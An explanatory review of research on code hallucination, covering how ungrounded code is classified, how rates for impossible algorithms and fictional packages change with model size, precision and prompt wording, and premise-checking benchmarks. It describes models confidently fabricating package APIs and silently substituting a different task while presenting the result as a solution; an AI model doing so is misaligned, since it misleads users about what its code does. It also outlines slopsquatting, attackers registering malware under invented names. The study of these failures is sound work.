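# How hallucination types in code generation relate to model scale and capability

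## What code hallucination is and how its types are told apart

Large language models write programs the way they write any other text, by producing one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another, each a likely continuation of the preceding text. Most faults in the resulting code are familiar to programmers, such as a loop that stops too early or a reversed condition. A model may also make stranger mistakes, such as writing detailed instructions for a software library that doesn't exist or a function for a mathematically impossible task, and the result reads as smoothly as correct code. Researchers call this code hallucination, borrowing a term already used for false statements in generated prose.

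Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 models in *Refusing the Impossible* and found that larger models hallucinate a good deal less with impossible algorithms, but that size helps much less with invented packages. Any claim about the effect of size therefore needs to distinguish between types of hallucination.

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes for others to install, and a module is a unit of code that a program loads with an import statement. A package's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, parameters and return values through which other programs use it. Install commands fetch packages from a public index called a registry, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) counted about 3.4 million packages on npm, 605,000 on PyPI and 170,000 on crates.io at the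 end of January 2025. Anyone with an email address can add a package to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

That openness makes invented names a security risk. An attacker can query a model many times, collect the package names it makes up, and register malicious code under them. A developer who later gets one of those names in an answer and runs the install command installs the attacker's code. This is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which the attacker registers misspellings of real package names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

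### The perfect debugger

Dasu and colleagues define a code hallucination as ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on an entity, a property or a claim that does not exist or cannot hold. A code error is a defect in a program whose algorithm and libraries are real. To separate the two, they ask whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on.

A function that should add up a list of numbers contains an error if its loop stops before the last element. Fixing it requires changing only the loop's bound.

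A script that imports a nonexistent module from a well-known machine-learning library contains a hallucination. The interpreter stops at the import line, so the fault is easy to find, but debugging can't make that line work. The programmer has to replace the module with something that exists, and probably rewrite every later line that called its functions.

A hallucination can also consist entirely of ordinary working code. One request in the benchmark that Dasu and colleagues built is for C++ code that counts the exact number of distinct elements in a stream using constant memory, however many distinct values appear. Suppose the answer is a function that hashes each element to one of 1,024 slots, marks the slot, and returns the number of marked slots, with a comment saying the count is exact. The function compiles, and it will probably pass a small test, because with ten distinct values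 and a good hash function, the chance that no two share a slot is about 96%. But it can never return a number above 1,024, and a larger table would only raise that limit. Exact counting provably needs memory that grows with the number of distinct values, so whoever debugs the function has to give up either constant memory, by storing every value seen so far, or exactness, by returning an estimate.

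Some cases are hard to classify with this test, such as when a model calls an API that exists but suits a different purpose. Dasu and colleagues treat the call as an error if the API could meet the requirement on some reading, and as a hallucination if the model attributes behaviour to the API that it does not have. The same line of code can therefore be either an error or a hallucination, depending on the explanation around it.

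### Which truth, which symptom, which behaviour

The same authors label each hallucinated response in three ways. They call these labels dimensions, and a response gets one value on each.

Groundedness describes what kind of truth the code violates. An absolute hallucination violates something that holds in every language and at every time, such as a program that decides whether any given program halts, or lossless compression that shrinks every input. A relative hallucination rests on something that is false now but could become true, such as the existence of a package, compiler flag or version that does not yet exist. The relative class also includes a fast (polynomial-time) solver for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic for which nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. The solver fits this class poorly, because a proof about 3-SAT would only reveal what was already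 true, whereas publishing a package changes what is true. For security, the useful category is missing packages and other software entities, because an attacker can create them.

Manifestation is how the fault appears, classified by the earliest stage of the toolchain that would catch it. A syntactic hallucination breaks the grammar of the language, so the parser rejects it. A semantic hallucination is well formed but relies on a package, module or function that does not exist, so it fails when the program tries to install, load or use it. A factual hallucination can compile and run, and only a comment, a function name or the surrounding prose is false. The missing module above is semantic and the distinct counter is factual, so a registry lookup can flag the module but not the counter.

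Behaviour records how the model responds to the request. The distinct-counting request can illustrate all four values:

- Confident fabrication: the response presents the 1,024-slot function as an exact counter, with no caveat.
- Hedged compliance: the response warns that exact counting in constant memory may be impossible, then supplies the function anyway.
- Task substitution: the response contains a counter that stores every value, and passes over the memory limit in silence.
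- Degenerate output: the response is a skeleton with placeholders, repeated text, or nothing at all.

Dasu and colleagues rank confident fabrication as the most severe behaviour because the user gets no signal that anything is wrong. Among manifestations, they rank factual hallucination as the most severe because the code runs. They count hedged compliance as hallucination rather than refusal, so someone who considers a clear warning sufficient would calculate lower hallucination rates from the same responses.

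In the study, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) assigned these labels, and one author labelled 138 responses by hand as a check. The two agreed on 94% of outcomes (hallucination, refusal or correct answer) and on the manifestation of 29 out of 30 hallucinations. They agreed on behaviour in only 67% of the 42 responses that both had labelled as hallucinations, and the authors call their behaviour figures indicative. A reported share of confident fabrications is therefore less reliable than a reported hallucination rate.

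### Sorting wrong code on solvable tasks

Earlier taxonomies sorted the bad code that models wrote for tasks that have a solution. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 3,120 programs and sorted the hallucinations by what the code conflicts with: the requirements (39.6%), other parts of the same code (25.5%) or outside knowledge (34.9%). They divided these categories into twelve types. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at functions from real Python projects and sorted hallucinations into conflicts with the task (43.5%), factual knowledge (31.9%) and the project itself (24.6%). *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), sorts by symptom instead: code that does not parse, crashes, gives wrong results or is of poor quality. These schemes describe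 bad code well, but they cannot use failed tests to tell a bug from a fabrication. The short loop and the missing module both fail, and the pass rate counts them the same way, while the false distinct counter may pass. An unsatisfiable request (one that no correct code can meet) removes the ambiguity, because every attempt at a solution is ungrounded. Dasu and colleagues pair such requests with solvable controls, which are requests changed just enough that correct code exists, so that a model gains nothing by refusing everything.

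Researchers disagree about what counts as a code hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include ordinary logic bugs, and their category for API knowledge contains both a call to Python's `timedelta` with a nonexistent `year` parameter (ungrounded, on the debugger test) and clumsy exception handling (an error). Lee and colleagues include missed corner cases. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, use the broadest definition, which covers any code that fails its functional tests. They argue that the practical goal is to detect incorrect code, whatever the cause. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts invented libraries, functions and parameters but excludes syntax errors, which it compares to bad grammar.

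Liu and colleagues also separate hallucinations from errors, but by a different criterion. They require a hallucination to conflict with an established fact so directly that spotting it takes no reasoning. Their example is a task on a number sequence whose second term the prompt gives as 3. They call it a hallucination when one program sets that term to 1, and a reasoning error when another has the right starting values but tries to read a term it has not yet computed. The perfect debugger would classify both as errors, since the sequence is real and either program can be fixed without changing the task. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and concluded that telling hallucinations from ordinary errors "remains difficult". A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.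 The debugger test suits the question of scale because it isolates the cases where the model lacked, or ignored, a fact about what exists or what is possible.

### Planted names and spontaneous inventions

Nonexistent entities get into code in two ways. In one, the prompt names a package that does not exist, to test whether the model objects. In the other, the prompt describes an ordinary task and the model introduces the nonexistent package itself. Krishna and colleagues call the resulting hallucinations "induced" and "natural" respectively. They found induced hallucinations at nearly double the natural rate, but cautioned that they had made far fewer attempts to induce them.

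The gap can be much wider across studies. Dasu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted every fictional npm and Rust package name planted in its prompts, while Churilov found that 4.8% of the same model's package references were invented when the prompts were ordinary programming questions. (The provider may have switched the model behind its public address around the time of Churilov's run.) Both figures can be right, because the two designs measure different things. When a prompt names a fictional package, any code that follows the instruction is a hallucination, so the rate measures how often the model accepts a false premise. An ordinary programming question can usually be answered with real packages, so the model hallucinates only if it invents one instead.

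The studies also count different units. Dasu and colleagues count responses to unsatisfiable requests, while Krishna and colleagues count prompts that led to at least one invented package. Churilov reports both the share of package mentions that are invented and the share of generations (whole responses) that contain an invented name. The five models rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention, 5.0%, but the lowest per generation, 2.2%, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code on almost a third of the prompts, and an empty response contains no package names. Refusing is correct when the prompt contains a planted name, but on an ordinary request it is a different kind of failure that lowers the per-generation rate.

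Whether a package counts as nonexistent also depends on the date used. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if it was registered only after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model could not have learned of it, whereas Churilov uses the registry as it stands when the code is generated. A module's name can also differ from its package's name (Python programmers install `beautifulsoup4` but import `bs4`), so simply looking up imported names in a registry may flag correct code. For this reason, Churilov had to drop 26 names from an earlier list of packages that all five of his models seemed to invent.

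### Scale and capability

Scale means parameter count. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so it has far more total parameters than active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion total but only 3 billion active, fewer than the older, dense CodeLlama 7B uses for each token. Whether Qwen3-Coder-Next counts as large or small therefore depends on the measure, and Dasu and colleagues use total parameters.

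Capability is what a model can do, and it depends on size and other factors, such as training data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters solved 33% of the problems at the first attempt, although CodeLlama with 7 billion solved only 26%.

Post-training, which follows the first long pass over raw text (pretraining), shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and refuses. Gao and colleagues describe its two usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's preferences between answers. They add that only the second stage contains a signal against unwanted output, because worked examples never show what to avoid. Models of equal size can invent packages at very different rates. Krishna and colleagues tested three 70-billion-parameter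 versions of Llama 3.1 from different developers, and the average share of prompts that produced an invented package was 22.8%, 12.8% and 1.8%.

Reasoning and tools can make a model more capable without adding parameters. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a tool or retrieval system supplies information that the weights may lack. Zhang and colleagues put ten related snippets from the project into CodeLlama's prompt without changing the model itself. The share of tasks it solved at the first attempt rose from 2.2% to 5.2%, which is still very low.

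The distinction is hard to apply to closed commercial models because their makers often do not publish parameter counts. For GPT-4o, Krishna and colleagues used an approximation of 200 billion parameters from another paper. Evidence about scale itself has to come mostly from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose size is public.

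## How impossible algorithms and nonexistent packages respond to model size

The most direct evidence on size comes from Dasu and colleagues' benchmark. They hand-wrote 270 requests meant to elicit ungrounded code and sent them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion total parameters. Each request has a memo, a one-sentence note explaining why the request is a trap and which name in the prompt, if any, is fictional. The requests cover Python, JavaScript, Java, C++, Go and Rust, and fall into three families.

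The theoretical impossibility family has eight subcategories, including unreachable speed guarantees, contradictory constraints, security myths, and algorithms that nobody has described. One example is a request for a Java module that guarantees agreement among computers on a fully asynchronous network, where a message may take arbitrarily long, even if one of the computers crashes. No deterministic protocol can be certain to reach agreement under those conditions, a result known as the FLP theorem after its authors' initials.

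The nonexistent entity family has twelve subcategories. In six, the requests refer to a fictional package, module or header for Python, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Java or C. In the other six, they refer to fictional standard-library functions, compiler flags, network protocols, language features, versions and system integrations. A typical request is for a short example that uses a fictional npm package to add fast routing to a web application.

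A smaller family includes misspelled names of real packages, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and textbook problems with a twist that makes the memorised answer wrong. Many of these requests have a good answer. A model can correct the spelling and use the real package, or solve the altered problem, such as finding the largest sum among even-length subarrays. "Unsatisfiable" therefore describes this family only loosely, and the comparison between impossible algorithms and nonexistent packages relies on the other two families.

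The benchmark also has 91 solvable controls, each a minimal edit of a trap request. The control for the consensus module adds the assumption that message delays eventually stay within a limit, and requires timeouts and clear failure handling. Well-known protocols such as Raft work under that assumption, so correct code exists. A control for a fictional Rust package replaces it with a real one that does the same job. Dasu and colleagues took the idea from safety tests that pair requests a model should refuse with harmless lookalikes.

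Each request uses one of ten conversational frames, such as a question from a learner or an order passed on from a tech lead. Wording affects the rates considerably, but all 17 models received the same wording, so it cannot explain why one model does better than another. Each model answered each of the 361 prompts once, giving 6,137 responses, so the study cannot show how much a model's answers would vary on a second run.

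### How far to trust the labels

The judge model received the memo along with each request and response, so it did not have to determine whether a package exists or a theorem applies. However, when a model used up its output tokens before answering, the judge often classified the empty answer as a refusal, presumably because the memo listed refusal as correct. A fixed rule therefore labels such responses as hallucinations, which affects 33 of the 6,137 responses.

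In the 138 responses that one author also labelled by hand, the judge mislabelled five grounded answers as hallucinations and three hallucinations as refusals. These errors nearly cancel out, so the judge counted 47 hallucinations and the human 45. The authors re-examined and resolved disagreements with the judge before calculating the 94% agreement, so a new labeller would probably agree with the judge less often. Errors this small could not produce the large differences between small and large models reported below, but they could matter for differences of a few points.

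Across all 17 models, 54% of responses to the 270 requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were grounded answers, such as code with the package name corrected. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 23% of requests, and the worst model had a rate of 90%.

Only one of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal. A model with a low hallucination rate in this study has therefore not earned it by refusing everything, and the rates can serve as a measure of whether models recognise the problem. The controls occasionally exposed fabrication where none was necessary. When asked for a 128-bit hash function with good mixing and few collisions in practice, the 14B model DeepCoder presented a named construction that does not exist. (B stands for billion parameters here and below.)

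### Hallucination rates by size

Dasu and colleagues divide the models into three groups by total parameters. The rates in the table are shares of responses.

| Type of request | Up to 7B | 14B to 32B | 80B and above | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.32 | −0.71 (p = 0.002) |
| Nonexistent entities | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.47 (p = 0.059) |
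| npm and Rust packages only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | |

The last column gives Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranking by size with their ranking by hallucination rate. The value is −1 if the larger of any two models always has the lower rate, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if size and hallucination rate were unrelated.

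The small models do about equally badly on theoretical impossibilities and nonexistent entities, with a gap of 4 points between the two families. The gap grows to 22 points in the middle group and 29 in the large group. The large models hallucinate 62% less than the small ones on theoretical impossibilities, 31% less on nonexistent entities, and only 15% less on npm and Rust packages. Most of the improvement in both families comes between the small and middle groups.

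Stronger models hedge more often, so the benefit of size would look somewhat larger if hedged compliance counted as refusal.

One prompt asked for code that uses a fictional npm package to load environment variables from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 fictional npm and Rust names. For this prompt, it gave an install command, a configuration API with several options, a TypeScript version, and a tip about keeping the file of secrets out of version control. The tip is good advice for real packages that do this job, which makes the rest of the answer more convincing.

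A version of the paper with twelve models groups them by performance instead of size, comparing the four with the highest overall hallucination rates to the four with the lowest. On five theory-heavy subcategories, the worst four hallucinated at a rate of 0.82 and the best four at 0.23. On fictional npm packages, Rust packages and system integrations, the rates were 0.98 and 0.87. Between the worst four and the best four, the rate fell from 0.80 to 0.11 on requests for impossible machine-learning guarantees, such as perfect accuracy on unseen data, and from 1.00 to 0.94 on npm packages.

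This comparison is partly circular because the same responses determine which models count as good. That guarantees some gap between the best and worst models, but it does not explain why the gap is 59 points for theory and 11 for the planted names. The result also depends on the choice of subcategories, since the three selected had the most plausible names. Across all requests that rest on something merely false today, including easier ones, the rate falls from 0.82 in the worst models to 0.41 in the best. That drop is not so different from the one for violations of universal truths, from 0.85 to 0.31. Better models do catch many nonexistent things, but they improve least on names that look like ordinary packages.

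### What one model contributes

Much of the large group's advantage on nonexistent entities comes from MiniMax-M3, which has 428B parameters. It hallucinated at a rate of 0.31 on nonexistent entities and 0.50 on npm and Rust packages, against group averages of 0.61 and 0.85. Every model answered the same requests, so the averages for the other four large models follow from simple arithmetic:

- Nonexistent entities: (5 × 0.61 − 0.31) / 4 ≈ 0.69
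- npm and Rust packages: (5 × 0.85 − 0.50) / 4 ≈ 0.94

The middle group's rates are 0.71 and 0.90. Without MiniMax-M3, models of 80B and above score two points higher than models of 14B to 32B on nonexistent entities and four points lower on npm and Rust packages. There are only 22 npm and Rust requests, so four points is less than one request per model. The drop is probably meaningless, but there is no sign of a gain either.

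The large models' advantage on theoretical impossibilities doesn't depend on MiniMax-M3 in the same way. Even if MiniMax-M3 never hallucinated in that family, the other four large models would average 0.40, still better than the middle group's 0.49.

MiniMax-M3 shows that a model can reject half of the fictional npm and Rust names. Size alone doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is more than 1.5 times as large and rejected none. MiniMax-M3's measured hallucination rates are probably a little too high, because it ran out of output tokens on 28 of the 361 prompts and an unanswered trap request counts as a hallucination. But it also failed badly on some of the names it accepted. It described a fictional npm package for cleaning user-supplied HTML as a lightweight library from Microsoft, which gives the reader less reason to check whether it exists.

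### Release year, precision and active parameters

The correlation between size and hallucination doesn't show that size is the cause, because the large models in the study differ from the small ones in several other ways. All four small models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five large ones from 2025 or 2026. Developers changed their training data and post-training methods over that period. A 7B model from 2026 might refuse many of the impossible requests that CodeLlama 7B accepted, but the study has no recent model of that size.

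The nearest substitute is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 21B total parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. Its hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities was 0.30, slightly lower than the average of the five large models, so a recent model of moderate size can match the large group in this family. On nonexistent entities its rate was 0.79, worse than the average for its own size group, so its ability to recognise impossible tasks did not extend to fictional packages.

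Dasu and colleagues also ran the models at different precisions, using 4-bit weights for those up to 32B and full precision for the larger ones. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely. Comparing the middle group with the large group therefore also compares two levels of rounding.

Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure or Suspect?* that rounding can greatly affect package names in the Go language. They asked five Qwen code models, from 0.5B to 14B, for commands that install Go packages, and measured the share of package references whose web address could not be reached. The table shows part of their results, for prompts derived from Stack Overflow questions.

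| Model size | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 43% | 96% |
| 7B | 34% | 10% |
| 14B | 29% | 37% |

The smallest model is 14 points worse than the largest at 8 bits and 59 points worse at 4 bits. Most of the 4-bit gap comes from the small model's poor tolerance of rounding, so comparing only the 4-bit versions would greatly overstate the effect of size.

The 7B model is an odd exception, because coarser rounding seems to have improved it. But it also named far fewer packages at 4 bits (1,655, down from 4,037), and its rate rose by about ten points on the study's two other sets of prompts. Haque and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that Go can sometimes download a package whose address does not respond. The models also introduced these names themselves, so the figures may not apply to names planted in a prompt.

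Rounding a model's weights seems to do less harm to its code as a whole than to the package names in it. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit weights cut memory use by about 70% without significantly reducing performance. Both findings may be right, because many different programs can pass the same tests, but a package name has to match exactly.

If 4-bit rounding raises hallucination rates on the benchmark, it does so only for models up to 32B, and the table of size groups overstates the benefit of size. On nonexistent entities, the large models other than MiniMax-M3 are two points ahead of the middle group, and a slight rounding effect could account for that whole difference. The effect would have to be much larger to explain the 17-point difference between the middle and large groups on theoretical impossibilities.

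Total parameters may also be the wrong measure of size, because several of the models are mixtures of experts. Ranking the models by active parameters would move gpt-oss-120b (about 5B) and Qwen3-Coder-Next (3B) from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

### Two pairs of models

Some of these differences disappear in comparisons between two sizes of the same model released in the same year. The study includes two such pairs, with opposite results.

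| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overall hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | September 2024 | 7.6B | 7.6B | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | November 2024 | 32.8B | 32.8B | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 20.9B | 3.6B | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 116.8B | 5.1B | 0.46 |

The Qwen2.5-Coder pair is the cleaner test of size. Both models are dense and ran with 4-bit weights. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one recipe for all six sizes in the series, with the same 5.5 trillion tokens of training. The release dates in *CodeReviewQA* (2025) are seven weeks apart. The larger model hallucinated on roughly 100 of the 270 requests and the smaller on roughly 186, and there is little besides size to explain the difference. Rounding the weights could have hurt the 7B model more, but in the Go experiment,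 going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights was worse for the 14B model on all three sets of prompts. Its rate rose by 8, 21 and 11 points, while the 7B model's fell by 24 points on the first set and rose by 11 and 9 on the other two.

The gpt-oss pair shows little benefit from size. The hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities fell slightly, from 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b to 0.26 in gpt-oss-120b, while the rate on nonexistent entities was 0.79 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two models share a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and went through similar post-training. They also differ little in numerical precision, because OpenAI post-trained both with over 90% of their weights stored at 4.25 bits each.

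The architecture may explain part of the contrast with Qwen. Both gpt-oss models send each token through four experts per layer, but the larger model chooses them from 128 and the smaller from 32. The additional experts give the larger model more room to store what it has learned without adding much computation per token. It does more computation mainly because it has 36 layers rather than the smaller model's 24. As a result, the larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

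The Qwen rate fell by 32 points over about 2.1 doublings in size, or 15 points per doubling. As a rough estimate, the same pace would lower the gpt-oss rate by about 38 points if size is measured in total parameters, and by about 8 if it is measured in active parameters. The observed change is zero, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way (treating the two sets of 270 responses as independent samples). That rules out the first forecast and is just about compatible with the second. Active parameters therefore look like the better guide here, although two models are a thin basis for a trend and no rate can keep falling at a constant pace.

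Active parameter counts are still not a good guide across developers. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B uses about twice as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-20b, yet its hallucination rate is 23 points higher. Release year isn't a reliable guide either, because Qwen2.5-Coder 32B is older than gpt-oss-120b and does nine points better. A larger active count also doesn't stop a model from accepting fictional packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37B parameters per token, more than any model in the table above, and accepted every fictional npm and Rust name.

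The larger gpt-oss model has more general knowledge. It scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for the smaller model, both without tools and at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-related tasks to its size. OpenAI also used almost ten times as much computing time to train the larger model. The larger model's rate on nonexistent entities was still no better, so a model can gain considerable general knowledge without getting better at recognizing that a package doesn't exist.

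The Qwen rates in the table combine all three families of requests. They are good evidence that size can reduce hallucination overall, but they can't show whether the larger model caught more fictional packages, more impossible algorithms, or both.

### Whether the two trends really differ

Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities but not nonexistent entities. The correlations don't establish this difference. The one for theoretical impossibilities is clearly significant and the one for nonexistent entities narrowly misses the 5% threshold, but both could easily come from the same underlying trend. With 17 models, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.89 to −0.35 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.78 to just above zero for nonexistent entities, so a true correlation of −0.6 would fit both.

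To compare the correlations directly, one can use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

*z*(*r*) = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

Ignoring the minus signs, this gives 0.887 for 0.71 and 0.510 for 0.47. The standard error of the difference, for two independent samples of 17, is √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.378. The difference of 0.377 is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but a correction would change little.)

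The two samples are not independent, however, because the same 17 models produced both sets of rates. A model that does well on theory probably does fairly well on entities too, and a test that accounts for this is more sensitive. The gain in sensitivity depends on how strongly the two rates correlate across models. If the correlation is 0.7, the difference rises to about 1.5 standard errors, which is still not significant. The correlation would have to be about 0.83 or higher for the difference to pass the 5% threshold.

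Correlations also measure how consistently a rate falls with size, but not how far it falls. A more direct test would subtract each model's rate on theoretical impossibilities from its rate on nonexistent entities and check whether that gap grows with size. The group averages suggest that it does, but the gap is already 49 points in gpt-oss-20b, larger than the average gap in any size group, and 54 in gpt-oss-120b. Differences in training between developers can therefore produce a large gap with little contribution from size.

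Dasu and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so other researchers can regenerate the responses and run this paired test. The test is worth repeating with each model left out in turn, because MiniMax-M3 contributes so much, and with active instead of total parameters. Adding small models from 2025 and 2026 and running every model at the same precision would isolate the effect of size better than any reanalysis of the existing 17 models.

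## Why a plausible request draws ungrounded code

Whether a model hallucinates depends heavily on what the user asks for. Dasu and colleagues pooled the responses of all 17 models and found ungrounded code in 94% of answers to requests for fictional npm packages and 86% of answers to requests for fictional system integrations. The combined rate was 42% for three kinds of theoretical impossibility (unreachable speed guarantees, machine-learning limits and security myths). Models hallucinated in 14% of responses to prompts with misspelled names of real packages and in 5% of responses to textbook problems with a twist.

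Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with requests that look ordinary, however impossible the task. The misspelling result supports this less than it seems to, because a model can correct a misspelled name by accident. A response passes if it uses the real package, and the correct spelling is probably the most likely continuation anyway, since it is far more common in training text. If the planted name is fictional, silently using a real package instead counts as task substitution, a form of hallucination. The comparison between 94% and 42% is fairer, because correct code can't satisfy either kind of request as written.

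### Ecosystems and individual prompts

Models also accept planted names more often in some programming ecosystems than in others. The table shows the share of responses that accepted a planted name or were otherwise ungrounded.

| Planted entity | All 17 models | Models of 80B and above |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 94% | 87% |
| Rust packages | 87% | 84% |
| C headers | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
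| PyPI modules | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

One possible explanation is the size of the registry. npm holds millions of packages, so an unfamiliar npm name has a good chance of being real. But Rust comes second, and its registry is much smaller than PyPI. Models may also do better when a well-documented library makes clear what exists. However, they hallucinated on 76% of requests for fictional C headers, and the benchmark's example is a header in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each ecosystem also has its own fictional names, and no subcategory has more than 20 prompts, so some of the differences may reflect how convincing the names are.

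*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much lower acceptance rate. It gave a locally run coding model ten prompts that named fabricated packages. The model tried to install the package under the requested name in only one case, used a nearby name in three, and used real packages in the other six. If the true acceptance rate were 50%, as for PyPI modules among the large models in the table, a result this low would occur only about 1% of the time. Scoring explains part of the gap, since *Names Can Hurt* counts a switch to a real package as a refusal, while Dasu and colleagues count a silent switch as a hallucination.

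When each response is scored 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if not, the identity of the prompt explains 34% of the variance across the whole benchmark and the identity of the model explains 15%. These are the shares of the total variation that lie between the averages of different prompts and between the averages of different models. Chance slightly inflates the prompts' share relative to the models', because each prompt's average rests on only 17 responses and each model's on 270. If outcomes were pure chance, prompts would still appear to explain about 6% of the variance and models less than 1%. Correcting for this lowers the prompts' share to about 30%, still twice the models' share.

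The remaining half or so of the variance comes from particular models failing on particular prompts, along with any randomness in a single response. The models differed little on some prompts. Of the 270 prompts, 33 caused at least 16 of the 17 models to fail. These included ten of the twelve npm prompts and six of the ten Rust prompts. Only ten prompts caused no failures.

### Routine work and open questions

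Across the benchmark's ten conversational frames, hallucination rates were highest when the request sounded like routine work and lowest when it sounded like a question.

| Frame | Prompts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 0.64 |
| Modernizing a service | 26 | 0.63 |
| "Here's a task", with an order to implement it | 31 | 0.61 |
| Bare command | 30 | 0.58 |
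| Request passed on from a tech lead | 29 | 0.56 |
| Deadline | 24 | 0.52 |
| Pair programming | 24 | 0.50 |
| "How can I", with a minimal example | 21 | 0.49 |
| Quick question | 30 | 0.44 |
| Learner's question | 32 | 0.43 |

The gap between the documentation frame and the two lowest frames is about 21 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. But each request appeared in only one frame, so the comparison is between different requests, which is why Dasu and colleagues call it observational. They assigned the frames pseudo-randomly, and the frames rank in the same order after subtracting each subcategory's average rate. Subtracting that average removes the effect of one frame having more npm requests than another, but not the effect of it having more convincing npm names.

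The interval also overstates the certainty of the effect, because the two frames it compares are the highest and lowest of ten. Judging by the published intervals, each frame's rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so ten frames with no effect would typically show a gap of about 17 points between the highest and the lowest. The pattern is more persuasive than the size of the gap, because the three frames worded as questions have the three lowest rates. If wording made no difference, that would happen once in 120 times, although this figure overstates the evidence because the frames were grouped after the results were known. Sending every request in all ten frames would settle whether wording matters.

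If the effect is real, it matters most for tools that automatically turn tickets or documentation tasks into prompts. It would also suggest that ignorance isn't the only cause, since the model's answer about a package changes when the question is part of a documentation task, even though the facts about the package stay the same.

### Finding faults and looking for them

Several explanations could account for this pattern. A model might be able to spot the false premise but not check for it, its training might have rewarded guessing, it might not detect that a name is unfamiliar, or it might defer to the user. Researchers have tested the first explanation on code, though not on fictional packages. The evidence for the others comes mostly from studies of question answering.

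The test on code is FPBench, short for Faulty Premises Bench, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, built from 600 problems in HumanEval and MBPP+, two public collections of short programming tasks. They damaged each problem in three ways, which gave 1,800 faulty problems:

- Misleading text: they inserted a comment or hint that contradicts the code, such as a note that a loop runs at most three times above a loop that never ends.
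- Random deletion: they removed a randomly chosen type of information, such as variable names, constants or operators.
- Targeted deletion: they scored every premise for importance and removed the one that came second.

The importance score gives a weight of 0.6 to a premise's direct effect on the chance of correct code, 0.3 to the information it carries about the code, and 0.1 to its interactions with other premises. Li and colleagues chose to remove the second most important premise because removing the most important one can make the problem collapse, while removing a trivial one may change nothing.

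Fifteen models received each faulty problem twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows the share of faults that some of these models reported with and without the instruction. The last column is the rate without the instruction divided by the rate with it.

| Model | Unprompted | Told to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
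| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

From the smallest to the largest of the three models in the Qwen3 family, the prompted rate rises by 16 points and the unprompted rate by only 7. If a model told to check would find every fault it reports unprompted, the ratio of the unprompted rate to the prompted rate is the share of detectable faults that it reports on its own. This share stays close to 40% at all three sizes, so larger Qwen3 models find more faults when told to check but don't report a larger share of them unprompted.

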